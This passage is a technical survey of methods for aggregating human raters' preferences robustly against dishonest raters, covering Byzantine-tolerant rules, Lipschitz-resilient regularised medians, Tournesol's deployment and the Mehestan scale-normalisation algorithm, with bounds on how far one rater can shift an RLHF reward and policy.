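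Melnyk and colleagues study voters who each rank all the candidates, with no trusted party to count the votes. Their first requirement, Pareto-Validity, is that if every honest voter ranks A above B, the final ranking must too. Their procedure runs for $t+1$ rounds, where $t$ is the number of Byzantine voters, and a different voter leads each round. The leader proposes a ranking, and the others adopt it unless it reverses a pair on which nearly everyone agrees. At least one leader is honest, and after that leader's round all honest voters hold the same ranking.

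This procedure tolerates fewer than a third Byzantine voters. A developer who sees every ranking doesn't need the rounds, but the same limit applies. Suppose three raters submit A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, and one of them is Byzantine. If it is the third, the result must rank B above C, because the other two raters both do. In the same way, the result must rank C above A if it is the first, and A above B if it is the second. Since the developer doesn't know which rater is Byzantine, the result would have to meet all three conditions, and no ranking can.

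The second requirement concerns the Kemeny median, the ranking that disagrees with the voters' rankings on the fewest pairs in total. Byzantine voters can prevent anyone from finding the honest voters' Kemeny median. Suppose eight honest raters and two Byzantine ones rank two answers, and the votes split five to five. The honest raters may have favored either answer five to three, so whichever one the developer picks, five of the eight may have preferred the other.

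In general, with $n$ voters, no deterministic method can guarantee total disagreement below

$$\frac{n/t}{n/t-2}$$

times the best possible. This ratio is 5/3 in the example. With 1% Byzantine voters it is 1.02, with 10% it is 1.25, and it approaches 3 as their share approaches a third. Melnyk and colleagues give a procedure that achieves it, so the bound can't be improved.

When raters split five to five, one could also declare a tie. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) extends breakdown analysis to rankings that allow ties, and adds a step called Downward Merge to the Kemeny median. In its experiments, this step made the resulting ranking harder to corrupt.

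These methods suit a small set of candidates better than a reward dataset. Each voter has to rank every candidate, and computing an exact Kemeny median is NP-hard even with four voters, so no known method computes it quickly for long lists.

### Combining vectors from raters

Other rules come from distributed training, in which many computers each calculate a gradient from their own data and a server combines the gradients. A developer can treat each rater as one of these computers and combine the raters' vectors, which can be gradients, sets of reward weights or lists of scores.

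Blanchard and colleagues point out that two colluding raters can defeat a rule that chooses the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One submits a vector so extreme that it pulls the average far from the honest raters' vectors, and the other submits that average, which then has the smallest total.

Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant vectors. For each rater's vector, it sums the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest other vectors, where $f$ is the number of Byzantine raters it must tolerate, and returns the vector with the smallest sum. Among the ten scores with one outlier of 100, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the smallest sum, and Krum returns one of them. MultiKrum averages several of the vectors with the smallest sums.

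Krum returns one rater's entire vector, including any mistakes in it. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers corruption that affects different raters in different coordinates, and proves that no rule of this kind can withstand it. For example, each of 100 raters might give a wild score to a different ten answers. Every vector then contains errors, but most of the scores for each answer are sensible. The coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean handle this case because they combine the scores for each answer separately.

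Centred clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced, starts from a guess $v$ and moves it by the average of the raters' clipped differences from it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

On the ten scores, with $v=1$ and $\tau=0.5$, the honest differences cancel and the outlier adds 0.05, so the estimate moves to 1.05. Further steps take it to 1.06, the same value the Huber estimator gives. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proved that the two methods are equivalent.

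### One coefficient for comparing the rules

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a common measure for such rules. A rule $R$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any group $S$ of $n-f$ raters,

$$\lVert R(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2 \ \le\ \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the group's average. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the variance within the group. If $S$ contains the honest raters and $\kappa=4$, the output is at most two honest standard deviations from the honest average.

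The table gives proven upper limits on $\kappa$, and a smaller number means a stronger guarantee. The figures for Krum and MultiKrum use bounds from *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), which gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. Those for centred clipping use the bound from Wang and colleagues.

| Rule | 1 Byzantine rater in 100 | 10 in 100 | 30 in 100 |
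| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 5.9 | 6.6 | 10.2 |
| MultiKrum, averaging $n-f$ vectors | 1.3 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4.1 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 7.9 |
| Centred clipping | 0.05 | 1.0 | 14.4 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

The trimmed mean and centred clipping get closer to the ordinary average as the number of Byzantine raters falls, so their coefficients approach zero. Krum and the median can differ from the average of diverse honest raters even when no rater is Byzantine.

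With 10 Byzantine raters in 100, Bareilles and colleagues' results place Krum's true coefficient between 1.2 and 6.6 and MultiKrum's between 0.5 and 2.6. Because these ranges overlap, MultiKrum's smaller upper limit doesn't prove that it has the better worst case.

The coefficient also predicted performance poorly in one of Allouah and colleagues' experiments. They trained an image classifier on 17 simulated computers, four of them Byzantine, and gave each computer a very different mix of handwritten digits. Under the most damaging of five attacks, the trimmed mean reached 27% accuracy and the geometric median 58%, although the trimmed mean's coefficient was less than half as large. Training without attackers reached 98%.

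The proposed remedy, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each vector with the average of its $n-f$ nearest vectors, counting itself, before aggregation. Bucketing, another remedy, averages small random groups of vectors instead. Mixing raised the two worst results to 79% and 75%. Its theoretical gain depends on how many raters are Byzantine. With one Byzantine rater in 100, mixing reduces the median's upper limit from 4.1 to 0.4, but with ten in 100 it raises the limit slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4.

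### How many raters the rules need

To tolerate ten Byzantine raters, the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean need at least 21 raters in total, and Krum needs 23 under its original proof. Karimireddy and colleagues proved their result for centred clipping only for Byzantine shares up to 10%, so it requires 100 raters. Wang and colleagues have since extended the result to any share below one half, which reduces the requirement to 21. However, their proof uses a clipping threshold $\tau$ based on the spread of the honest vectors, which a developer has to estimate.

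The guarantees at these minimum numbers of raters are weak. With 21 raters, the trimmed mean's coefficient is 660, which allows an error of about 26 times the standard deviation among honest raters. Guaranteeing an error of at most one standard deviation takes 89 raters for the trimmed mean and 100 for centred clipping. The proven error bounds for Krum and the median stay above one standard deviation no matter how many honest raters take part.

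If raters supply lists of scores, these numbers apply to each answer rather than to the whole dataset, so the median gives no protection on an answer with only one score. Krum and centred clipping compare whole vectors, so they need a way to fill in missing scores. The next approach, Lipschitz resilience, limits a rater's effect even on an answer with few scores.

Fitting a separate reward for each rater gives every rater a complete vector, but each must then provide enough labels for a reliable fit. Noise in the fits increases the spread among honest raters' vectors, which increases the error the guarantee allows.

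Gradients avoid this problem because the developer can calculate one from even a few labels. An attacker who only chooses between two answers also has less freedom than a Byzantine computer in distributed training, which can send any vector, because those choices can produce only certain gradients. Centred clipping fits this setting best because it can process the raters one at a time, whereas Krum has to compare every pair of gradients.

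A rater can still exploit repeated training rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any rule for combining gradients that ignores earlier rounds leaves an error that more training can't remove. In every round, the attacker adds a bias too small to stand out from the noise in the honest gradients, and the biases accumulate. Their defence averages each participant's gradients over many rounds before combining them, so the honest noise shrinks and the steady bias becomes visible. For preference data, this requires the developer to know which labels came from the same rater.

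### When honest raters disagree

Byzantine Spectral Ranking assumes that all honest raters share one set of weights, and the original proof for Krum assumes that honest vectors come from one distribution. Raters with different values violate both assumptions. Suppose nobody is lying, 60% of raters choose A over B 75% of the time, and the other 40% choose A 25% of the time. A then gets 55% of the pooled votes, which gives a score gap of 0.20. Under Byzantine Spectral Ranking's guarantee, the 40% count as potential attackers and the target is the majority's gap of 1.10, so the minority's votes count for less as the method gets more accurate.

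In Datar and colleagues' simulations, the filter dropped flagged raters only if they made up at least 5% of those who judged the item. Among 100 raters, it would therefore remove a group of ten flagged dissenters but not a group of four.

The robustness coefficient doesn't require honest raters to agree, but it can leave a sincere minority with no influence. Suppose 90 raters give an answer a score of 0 and ten sincerely give it 10, so the average is 1. A rule designed to tolerate ten Byzantine raters has to meet its guarantee for every group of 90, including the 90 who agree. Their variance is zero, so any rule with a finite coefficient must return exactly 0. Bareilles and colleagues consider this obvious, since any reasonable rule should return a value that $n-f$ participants share. That is sensible for computers estimating the same gradient, but people judging an answer can sincerely disagree.

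Melnyk and colleagues make no assumption about how similar the honest rankings are. A sincere dissenter counts as honest, and their ranking is included in the total disagreement that the Kemeny median minimises. They can still be outvoted, but the method doesn't treat an unusual ranking as a sign of bad faith.

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, write that a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions can produce the same gradients as an attacker spreading medical misinformation. They call telling the two apart an open problem. They suggest using a small set of trusted participants to define an acceptable range, or treating anyone too far from a shared starting point as adversarial. Either method would make attacks harder, but whoever chose the trusted participants or the starting point would also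 be deciding which sincere views count.

These methods classify a rater as Byzantine by how their data compare with everyone else's, regardless of motive. They therefore treat a sincere dissenter as Byzantine whenever the dissenter's labels fall outside the variation assumed for honest raters.

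## Lipschitz-bounded aggregation

Byzantine-resilient rules work only while bad raters remain a minority, and on a rarely judged answer a single rater may be the majority. Lipschitz resilience instead limits how far each rater can move each score, whoever else takes part. Allouah and colleagues introduced this guarantee. Suppose a rule $V$ takes the raters' scores $\theta$ and returns a combined score $V_a(\theta)$ for each answer $a$. The rule is $L$-Lipschitz resilient if

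$$\big|V_a(\theta) - V_a(\theta_{-n})\big| \le L$$

for every answer $a$, every rater $n$ and every possible set of scores, where $\theta_{-n}$ is the same data without rater $n$. The left side is the rater's influence, as defined at the start. The developer chooses $L$, and the limit holds whatever the other raters submit.

### No honest majority needed

Removing $F$ raters one at a time changes a score by at most $F \times L$. With $L = 0.1$, three malicious raters can shift an answer's score by at most 0.3, no matter how many honest raters judged that answer.

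Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026), in *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces*, prefer this guarantee to a breakdown point, which does not measure how much damage a minority below the threshold can do. Lipschitz resilience has no threshold. The possible damage grows steadily with the number of malicious raters and stays finite even if all raters are malicious. It can still be large, since a thousand fake accounts with full voting rights could move a score by 100.

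The definition limits how much a score can change when one rater is removed. Replacing a rater's scores means removing one set and adding another, so a rater who switches from honest to dishonest scores can change the result by up to $2L$. The limit applies to each answer separately, so someone who scores 10,000 answers can move each of them by up to $L$, and a developer may still want to cap the number of answers each rater scores. In the general version, each rater has a weight, and a rater with half the usual weight can move a score by at most $L/2$.

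Resilience alone is easy to achieve. A rule that gives every answer a score of 0 is perfectly resilient, but it is useless because it ignores the raters. It is harder to find a rule that limits each rater's influence and still reflects what the raters think.

### How the median fails

The mean is not Lipschitz resilient for any $L$, because one rater can set it to any value. Allouah and colleagues proved that the median isn't either.

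The simplest counterexample is the earlier case of a single rater, whose score is the median. Removing that rater changes the result from their score to a default, say 0, so no fixed $L$ bounds the change for every score the rater could give.

Having more raters doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 50 raters give an answer 0 and 50 give it 10. Any number from 0 to 10 is a median, and the usual convention picks 5. One more rater who gives 10 raises the median to 10, and one who gives 0 lowers it to 0. The same thing happens with 5,000 raters on each side. The extra vote's effect grows with the distance between the two groups' scores, so again no $L$ is large enough. The median's high breakdown point doesn't prevent one ordinary-looking vote from deciding the result.

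### The quadratically regularised median

The median is the value $z$ that minimises the total distance $\sum_n |z-\theta_n|$, so each rater pulls on it with a force of 1, as with the geometric median. When the two camps are equal, their pulls cancel and nothing resists the next rater. Allouah and colleagues add a term that pulls $z$ back towards 0:

$$\mathrm{QRMed}_L(\theta) = \arg\min_z \left[\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z-\theta_n|\right].$$

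The new term pulls with strength $z/L$, so it resists more as $z$ moves away from 0. The raters' combined pull is the number of scores above $z$ minus the number below it. Setting the two equal gives

$$z = L \times (\text{scores above } z - \text{scores below } z).$$

The only exception is that $z$ can settle exactly on a score that some raters gave, because those raters then oppose moving it in either direction.

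| Scores | Mean | Median | Regularised median, $L=0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Five at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ten at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eight at 1, four at −1,000 | −333 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 50 at 0, 50 at 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 at 0, 51 at 10 | 5.05 | 10 | 0.1 |

A single rater can raise an answer's score to at most 0.1, even by rating it a million. Five raters who all rate it 1 raise the score to 0.5, and ten raise it to 1, where it stays if more raters agree.

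In the fourth row, the eight raters who gave 1 would have produced 0.8 by themselves. The four hostile raters reduced this by 0.4, which is $4L$. The ordinary median did better in this row because they did not affect it. The regularised median is useful for cases like the first and last rows, where the ordinary median gives one person control of the result.

Another way to compute the same number is to add $N+1$ dummy scores, spaced $2L$ apart from $-NL$ to $NL$, to the $N$ raters' scores and take the ordinary median of them all. For five raters and $L=0.1$, the dummies are −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If all five raters give 1, the median of the eleven values is 0.5.

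The proof that this rule is $L$-Lipschitz resilient uses how quickly the slope of the minimised function rises. Let $q$ be the result with every rater included and $q'$ the result without rater $n$.

1. The slope of $z^2/2L$ rises by $1/L$ for each unit that $z$ increases. The slopes of the other terms never fall. The slope of the whole function therefore rises by at least $1/L$ per unit, a property called strong convexity.
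2. At $q'$, the slope without rater $n$ is zero. Rater $n$'s own term has a slope between −1 and 1, so including that rater again gives a slope of at most 1 in size.
3. At $q$, the slope with every rater is zero. Between $q'$ and $q$ it therefore changes by at most 1, but it must also change by at least $|q-q'|/L$. Hence $|q-q'| \le L$.

The function has a corner at each rater's score, so it has no single slope there. The full proof allows any slope between those on the two sides of the corner.

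### What the median gives up

Bonnet-Weill and colleagues describe two drawbacks of such a strong guarantee. When all raters give the same score, the result may differ from it, as happened with the five raters above. The result may also stay the same when every score shifts by the same amount. If the ten raters in the table had all given 101 instead of 1, the regularised median would still have been 1.

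The choice of zero point matters because every answer's score starts there and raters have to move it away. On a scale from 0 to 10, a new answer starts with the worst possible score if the default is 0 and an average score if the default is 5. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues make this choice explicit by replacing 0 with an anchor that the developer sets.

They also give the formula a Bayesian interpretation. The regularised median is the most probable true score if raters' scores follow a heavy-tailed Laplace distribution around the truth and the developer starts with a bell-shaped belief centred on the anchor. In Allouah and colleagues' version, the variance of that belief is $L$. At $L=0.1$ its standard deviation is 0.32, so the developer is acting as if nearly certain, before anybody has rated the answer, that the answer's true score lies between about −0.6 and 0.6. This assumption is mild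 if honest scores rarely exceed 1 but strong if they often reach 5, so the effect of a given $L$ depends on the spread of the scores.

In Bonnet-Weill and colleagues' version, the raters' weights always add up to 1. With 100 equally weighted raters, replacing one rater's score moves the result by at most $L/100$, and this limit shrinks as more raters join. However, the result can never move further than $L/2$ from the anchor, no matter how many raters agree. Allouah and colleagues' version keeps the same limit per rater regardless of the number of raters, so enough raters can move the result to any value.

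Bonnet-Weill and colleagues extend the method from single scores to lists of numbers and to probability distributions. A distribution could represent a rater whose opinion is uncertain because they have given few labels. For one kind of regularised median on distributions, they prove only a weaker guarantee, called Hölder resilience, under which a group's effect is limited by a power of its share of the weight. If that power were one half, a group with 1% of the weight could have up to 10% of the maximum effect.

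The method is already used by Tournesol, a public website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which one more people should see. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Solidago*. They report that more than 10,000 active users had supplied over 190,000 comparisons of about 35,000 videos, so the average video appeared in only about eleven. The system fits separate scores to each user's comparisons, puts them on a common scale, and combines the scores for each video with $L=0.1$.

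Tournesol uses a regularised 20th percentile instead of a median, to favour videos that nearly everyone approves of over videos that half the users love and half dislike. A user who scores a video below its current score pulls four times as hard as one who scores it above, so one user can lower the score by up to 0.1 but raise it by only 0.025. The paper's printed formula has the two strengths the other way round, which would favour videos that only a minority rate highly. In simulations, larger values of $L$ gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy. Smaller values were more accurate when fewer were, though the system's checks on who is trustworthy also helped.

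### The Lipschitz-robustified mean

Suppose 56 raters give an answer 1 and 24 give it −1. The median is 1, and so is the regularised median with $L=0.1$. The mean is 0.4, and it is the only one of the three that reflects how many people objected. Allouah and colleagues wanted a rule that returns the mean in cases like this and is still resilient. They needed it mainly for rescaling raters who use different ranges of scores. Their Lipschitz-robustified mean has three steps:

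1. Compute the regularised median with $L/4$ in place of $L$, and use it as a centre.
2. Move any score that is more than $LN/4$ from the centre to the edge of that range, where $N$ is the number of raters who scored the answer.
3. Average the results.

The allowed range widens as more raters join, but each rater's share of the average shrinks at the same rate, so the two effects cancel. Removing one rater moves the centre by at most $L/4$ and each edge by at most another $L/4$ relative to the centre. Losing that rater's own score, one of $N$ in a range of width $LN/2$, changes the average by at most $L/2$. The three changes add up to at most $L$.

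The result equals the plain mean if every score lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ and at least $8\Delta/L$ raters have judged the answer. The centre then also lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, and the range extends at least $2\Delta$ either side of it, so the range contains every score and none has to be moved. With scores between −1 and 1 and $L=0.1$, this takes 80 raters. In the example, the centre is 0.8, the range runs from −1.2 to 2.8, and the result is 0.4. The developer doesn't have to know $\Delta$, as they would with an ordinary clipped mean.

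With few raters, this rule gives a result closer to 0 than the regularised median does. If three raters all give 1, the result is 0.15, compared with 0.3 from the regularised median. With ten such raters, this rule gives 0.5, and it takes twenty to reach 1.

Preference datasets often have only a few judgements per pair, so combining scores separately for each answer with $L=0.1$ would leave nearly every score close to its default. A reward model uses judgements of one answer to help score similar answers, so in RLHF a cap on each rater's influence has to apply to the model's parameters.

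### From scores to a trained reward

The strong-convexity proof carries over to parameters almost unchanged. Suppose training chooses parameters $w$ to minimise

$$J(w) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \sum_i \ell_i(w),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the total loss on rater $i$'s comparisons. Assume each $\ell_i$ is convex and its gradient never has a length above $G$. Removing a rater then moves the fitted parameters by at most

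$$\lVert w - w_{-i}\rVert \le \frac{G}{\lambda}.$$

At the parameters fitted without rater $i$, the sum of the other raters' loss and the penalty has zero gradient. Putting rater $i$ back adds a gradient of length at most $G$. The total gradient changes by at least $\lambda$ for each unit of distance, so the new minimum is at most $G/\lambda$ away. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) proves a general form of this bound and uses it to calculate how much noise privacy requires. The regularised median has the same structure with $G=1$ and $\lambda=1/L$.

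For a linear reward, an answer's score is the dot product of $w$ and the answer's feature vector. If every feature vector has norm at most 1, each answer's score changes by at most $G/\lambda$. The trained reward is then Lipschitz resilient with $L=G/\lambda$, even on answers that nobody judged.

The developer still has to keep each rater's total gradient within $G$. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the gradient for one label has a norm below 2, so 50 labels from one rater could have a total gradient norm close to 100. Weighting each rater's labels so that the weights sum to at most 1 reduces $G$ to 2, and $\lambda=20$ then gives $L=0.1$. Fixed weights suit this proof better than clipping because clipped gradients are not always the gradients of a convex loss.

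This requires a heavy penalty. In the earlier example of an answer Z that only one rater had judged, a single label gave Z a score of 1.63 under a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$. $G$ is 1 in that example, so guaranteeing $L=0.1$ would take $\lambda=10$. With that penalty, 100 raters would have to prefer Z for it to reach the same score.

Chaudhuri and colleagues write the loss as an average over $n$ people instead of a sum. With a penalty of $\Lambda$ on that average, replacing one person's record moves the parameters by at most $2/(n\Lambda)$. For 1,000 people and $\Lambda=0.01$, the limit is 0.2. If $\Lambda$ stays fixed, the limit shrinks as more people are added, but the penalty also becomes heavier relative to any one person's labels.

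Honest comparisons also limit a rater's influence, because they add curvature to the loss. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, use this curvature to bound how much changing one label can alter a linear Bradley–Terry reward. The bound shrinks as the comparisons cover the least-tested combination of features more thoroughly. It grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because near-unanimous comparisons add little curvature. This protection requires nothing extra, but it is weakest on subjects that few people have rated, and it covers a change to one label rather than to everything a rater contributed.

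### Why a neural reward model has no such guarantee

A neural network's loss is not convex, so it can have several separate minima. The learned reward might favor long answers at one minimum and detailed answers at another. Both rewards could fit the training labels about equally well but score new answers differently.

When a loss is not convex, a rater with a small gradient can still move the best parameter a long way. For example, the function $(w^2-1)^2$ has two equally deep valleys, at $w=-1$ and $w=1$. Suppose the other raters' labels add $0.005w$, which makes the valley near −1 slightly deeper. A new rater then adds $-0.01w$, which makes the valley near 1 deeper. The best parameter jumps by about 2, although the new rater's gradient has a size of only 0.01. Adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ makes this loss convex only when $\lambda$ is at least 4, and by then a single minimum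 near 0 has replaced both valleys. In a real network, a small change in the parameters can also cause a large change in the reward.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gives some idea of how loosely preference data determine a reward in practice. It describes ten reward models trained independently on the same preference data. They shared one language model, Gemma-2B-IT, and differed only in a small final part with about 2,000 trainable weights. The variance of the ten scores given to the same answer ranged from 3 to 14, a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.7. Some of this variance may come from a harmless constant shift in all of one model's scores. Even so, a developer who retrained a model without one rater and saw a score move by 1 could not attribute that change to the rater.

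A developer can recover the guarantee by keeping the network's internal features fixed and training only a final linear layer with a strong penalty. The parameter bound then applies, as long as the features were learned without the raters' labels. The reward will probably be less accurate than one from a fully trained network.

Another option is to train a separate reward model on each rater's labels and take the regularised median of the models' scores for each answer. Removing a rater then removes one input to the median, so the limit of $L$ holds for any kind of model, including a neural network. As with the Byzantine rules, each rater must provide enough labels for a reliable fit. The models' scores also need a common scale that is hard to manipulate.

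### A capped reward is not a capped policy

Under the formula for the ideal policy given at the start, changing the gap between two answers' rewards by $\Delta$ multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\Delta/\eta}$. Here $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained policy close to its starting point, which is $1/\beta$ in the earlier notation. A rater who can raise one answer's reward by $L$ and lower another's by $L$ can therefore change the odds by a factor of up to

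$$e^{2L/\eta}.$$

For $L=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$, the factor is $e^4$, or about 55. If the system were choosing between a safe answer and a dangerous one, and gave the dangerous one 1% of the time, one rater could raise that to 36% and two could raise it to 97%. With a larger $\eta$ of 0.5, one rater could raise it only to 1.5%.

This worst case is easy to reach under the regularised median. If nobody else has scored either answer, a rater who scores one answer 100 and the other −100 moves the answers' rewards to 0.1 and −0.1. In the limiting case where $\eta$ is zero, the system always gives its highest-scoring answer, so any positive $L$ lets one rater decide between two answers whose rewards are close enough.

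Zhang and colleagues proved that the same factor limits how much the probability of any single answer can change. They concluded that an answer sampled from such a policy is differentially private without added noise, with $\varepsilon = 2L/\eta$, which is 4 in the example. The privacy protection weakens as more answers are sampled, because $\varepsilon$ adds up across them, but the limit on each answer's probability stays the same.

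To keep one rater from more than doubling the policy's odds at $\eta=0.05$, a developer needs $L$ to be at most 0.017. Under the regularised median, it would then take 58 unanimous raters to give an answer a score of 1, compared with ten at $L=0.1$. The developer could instead raise $\eta$, but then the system would learn less from all the raters.

These limits apply to the policy that training aims for, which actual training only approximates. If every answer's probability is within a factor $c$ of its ideal value, both with and without the rater, Zhang and colleagues' argument still works, but the limit is $c^2$ times as large. That condition is hard to check for a large language model because there are too many possible answers.

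The policy can also avoid answers whose rewards are based on little evidence. In a simpler setting with a fixed list of choices, Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ from the reward of a choice with $N$ ratings. A choice with one rating loses ten times as much as a choice with 100. This makes it harder for a single rater to promote an obscure answer, but it also penalizes good answers that few people have seen. Because $N$ counts ratings rather than raters, one person could remove most of the penalty by rating the same choice 100 times, unless the developer also limits how much each rater contributes.

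## Putting raters on a common scale without reopening the door

A regularised median treats a 5 from one rater and a 5 from another as the same opinion, even if one rater is harsher or uses a wider range of scores. Reward models fitted separately to each rater's comparisons also differ in scale.

Differences in harshness do little harm to the ranking when every rater judges every answer, because a harsh rater lowers every answer's average by the same amount. With sparse ratings, these differences make the ranking unfair. If a harsh rater judges answer A and a generous one judges answer B, B can rank higher even though both raters would have preferred A.

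The usual remedy is to multiply each rater's scores by a factor and add an offset, both chosen to make scores comparable across raters. Choosing them well requires comparing raters with one another, which gives each rater a new kind of influence. A rater who shifts another rater's factor changes every score that person gave, including scores for answers the first rater has never seen, and a rater who shifts the shared scale changes the scores of all answers.

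### Why normalising each rater alone fails

The safest factor and offset would depend only on a rater's own scores. Min-max normalisation, for example, sets a rater's lowest score to 0 and highest to 1, so other raters can't affect the result. An example from Allouah and colleagues shows why this isn't enough. Four answers have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and all raters agree on them. Half of the raters score only the first three answers and report each true score minus 1. The other half score only the last three and report each true score doubled, plus 2.

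| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True score | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| First group reports | −3 | −2 | 0 | – |
| Second group reports | – | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| First group after min-max | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | – |
| Second group after min-max | – | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Average after min-max | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Mehestan, with enough raters | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

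The true gaps between neighbouring answers are in the ratio 1:2:1, but the averages after min-max normalisation have gaps in the ratio 1:4:1. The first group never saw answer 4, so normalisation gives answer 3 that group's top mark, and the second group never saw answer 1, so answer 2 gets that group's bottom mark.

The distortion can be much worse. Suppose answer number $a$ has a true score of $a$, and each rater scores answers 1, 2 and one other. Min-max normalisation gives that other answer a 1 whichever it is, so every answer from number 3 onwards ends up with the same score. With 100 answers, the averaged scores have a correlation of only 0.24 with the true ones, and the correlation falls towards zero as the number of answers grows. Allouah and colleagues used this construction to prove that a rule that normalises each rater separately and then combines the scores answer by answer cannot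 always recover preferences that all raters share. The proof needs technical conditions that the usual normalisations and the mean, median and regularised median all meet.

### Mehestan's four steps

Their own algorithm, Mehestan, is named after an early Asian parliament. It lets raters vote on one another's scales and caps the effect of those votes:

1. **Normalise each rater.** Apply min-max normalisation, which turns rater $n$'s score for answer $a$ into $\tilde\theta_{na}$, between 0 and 1.
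2. **Vote on factors.** Rater $m$ votes on rater $n$'s factor if there is a pair of answers that each of them scored differently. The vote is the average, over all such pairs $(a,b)$, of $|\tilde\theta_{ma}-\tilde\theta_{mb}|\,/\,|\tilde\theta_{na}-\tilde\theta_{nb}|$. Rater $n$'s factor $s_n$ is the Lipschitz-robustified mean of these votes, computed so that it defaults to 1 when nobody can vote.
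3. **Vote on offsets.** Rater $m$'s vote on rater $n$'s offset is the average of $s_m\tilde\theta_{ma}-s_n\tilde\theta_{na}$ over the answers both scored. The offset $\tau_n$ is the robustified mean of these votes and defaults to 0.
4. **Combine the scores.** For each answer, take the regularised median of $s_n\tilde\theta_{na}+\tau_n$ over the raters who scored it.

In the example, both groups saw answers spanning a true range of 3, so their scores already have the same units after step 1. Every vote in step 2 is therefore for a factor of 1. In step 3, the second group's normalised scores for the two shared answers are 0.33 lower than the first group's. Half of the votes on a first-group rater's offset are therefore 0 and half are −0.33, which average −0.17. Raters in the second group get +0.17. The two groups then agree exactly on the answers they share, and the final scores have the correct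 1:2:1 gaps.

The scaling factors matter when raters score answers that span different ranges. If the second group had scored only answers 2 and 3, min-max normalisation would have stretched a true range of 2 to fill the scale. Step 2 would then multiply their scores by 5/6 and the first group's by 5/4.

An ordinary average in step 2 would be easy to exploit. Suppose a rater gives two answers normalised scores of 0.500 and 0.501, and an attacker scores only those two answers, giving them 0 and 1. The attacker has then voted for a scaling factor of 1,000. If 99 other people vote for a factor of 1, the average is about 11, so one person has stretched all of that rater's scores about elevenfold. Allouah and colleagues also describe the opposite attack, in which someone shrinks the scale of a rater they disagree with until that rater seems almost indifferent.

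### How the caps add up

Each robust step in Mehestan runs with $L/7$ in place of $L$. The sevenths come from following one rater's removal through the algorithm:

- Every other rater's factor changes by at most $L/7$. Normalised scores never exceed 1, so no rescaled score changes by more than $L/7$ either.
- Each vote on an offset compares two rescaled scores, so it changes by at most $2L/7$. The robustified mean can double a change in its inputs, which makes $4L/7$, and losing the removed rater's own vote adds another $L/7$. Offsets therefore change by at most $5L/7$.
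- Factor and offset together change a score by at most $6L/7$, and the regularised median passes on no more than that. Losing the removed rater's own score in step 4 adds the last $L/7$.

The total is $L$, so Mehestan is $L$-Lipschitz resilient even though every rater helps set everyone else's scale. A rater's direct influence on an answer is limited to a seventh of $L$, because the rest is reserved for indirect influence. At $L=0.1$, an answer needs 70 unanimous raters to reach a final score of 1, compared with ten when the scores are already on a common scale.

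The cap also limits rescaling. With $N$ raters voting, a rater's scaling factor can differ from 1 by at most $LN/14$. At $L=0.1$, five voters can therefore change it by at most 0.04, and doubling it takes at least 140 voters.

### How many raters it takes to recover a shared opinion

Allouah and colleagues call the property that individual normalisation lacks sparse unanimity. A rule has it if, for any true scores $\theta_*$, there is a number $N_0$ such that the rule recovers $\theta_*$, up to a change of scale and offset, whenever three conditions hold:

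- Every rater reports $\theta_*$ on their own scale, for the answers they scored.
- Every two raters share at least one pair of answers that both scored differently.
- At least $N_0$ raters scored each answer.

The number $N_0$ may depend on the true scores but not on who scored what. The main theorem states that Mehestan is sparsely unanimous with

$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest nonzero gap}}\right)^2.$$

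In the example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so $L=0.1$ gives $80 \times 16 = 1{,}280$ raters per answer. The proof in the appendix doesn't quite support this figure, because it applies the robustified mean with parameter $L$, while the algorithm uses $L/7$, which needs seven times as many raters. Correcting this raises the constant from 8 to 56 and the sufficient number of raters per answer to 8,960.

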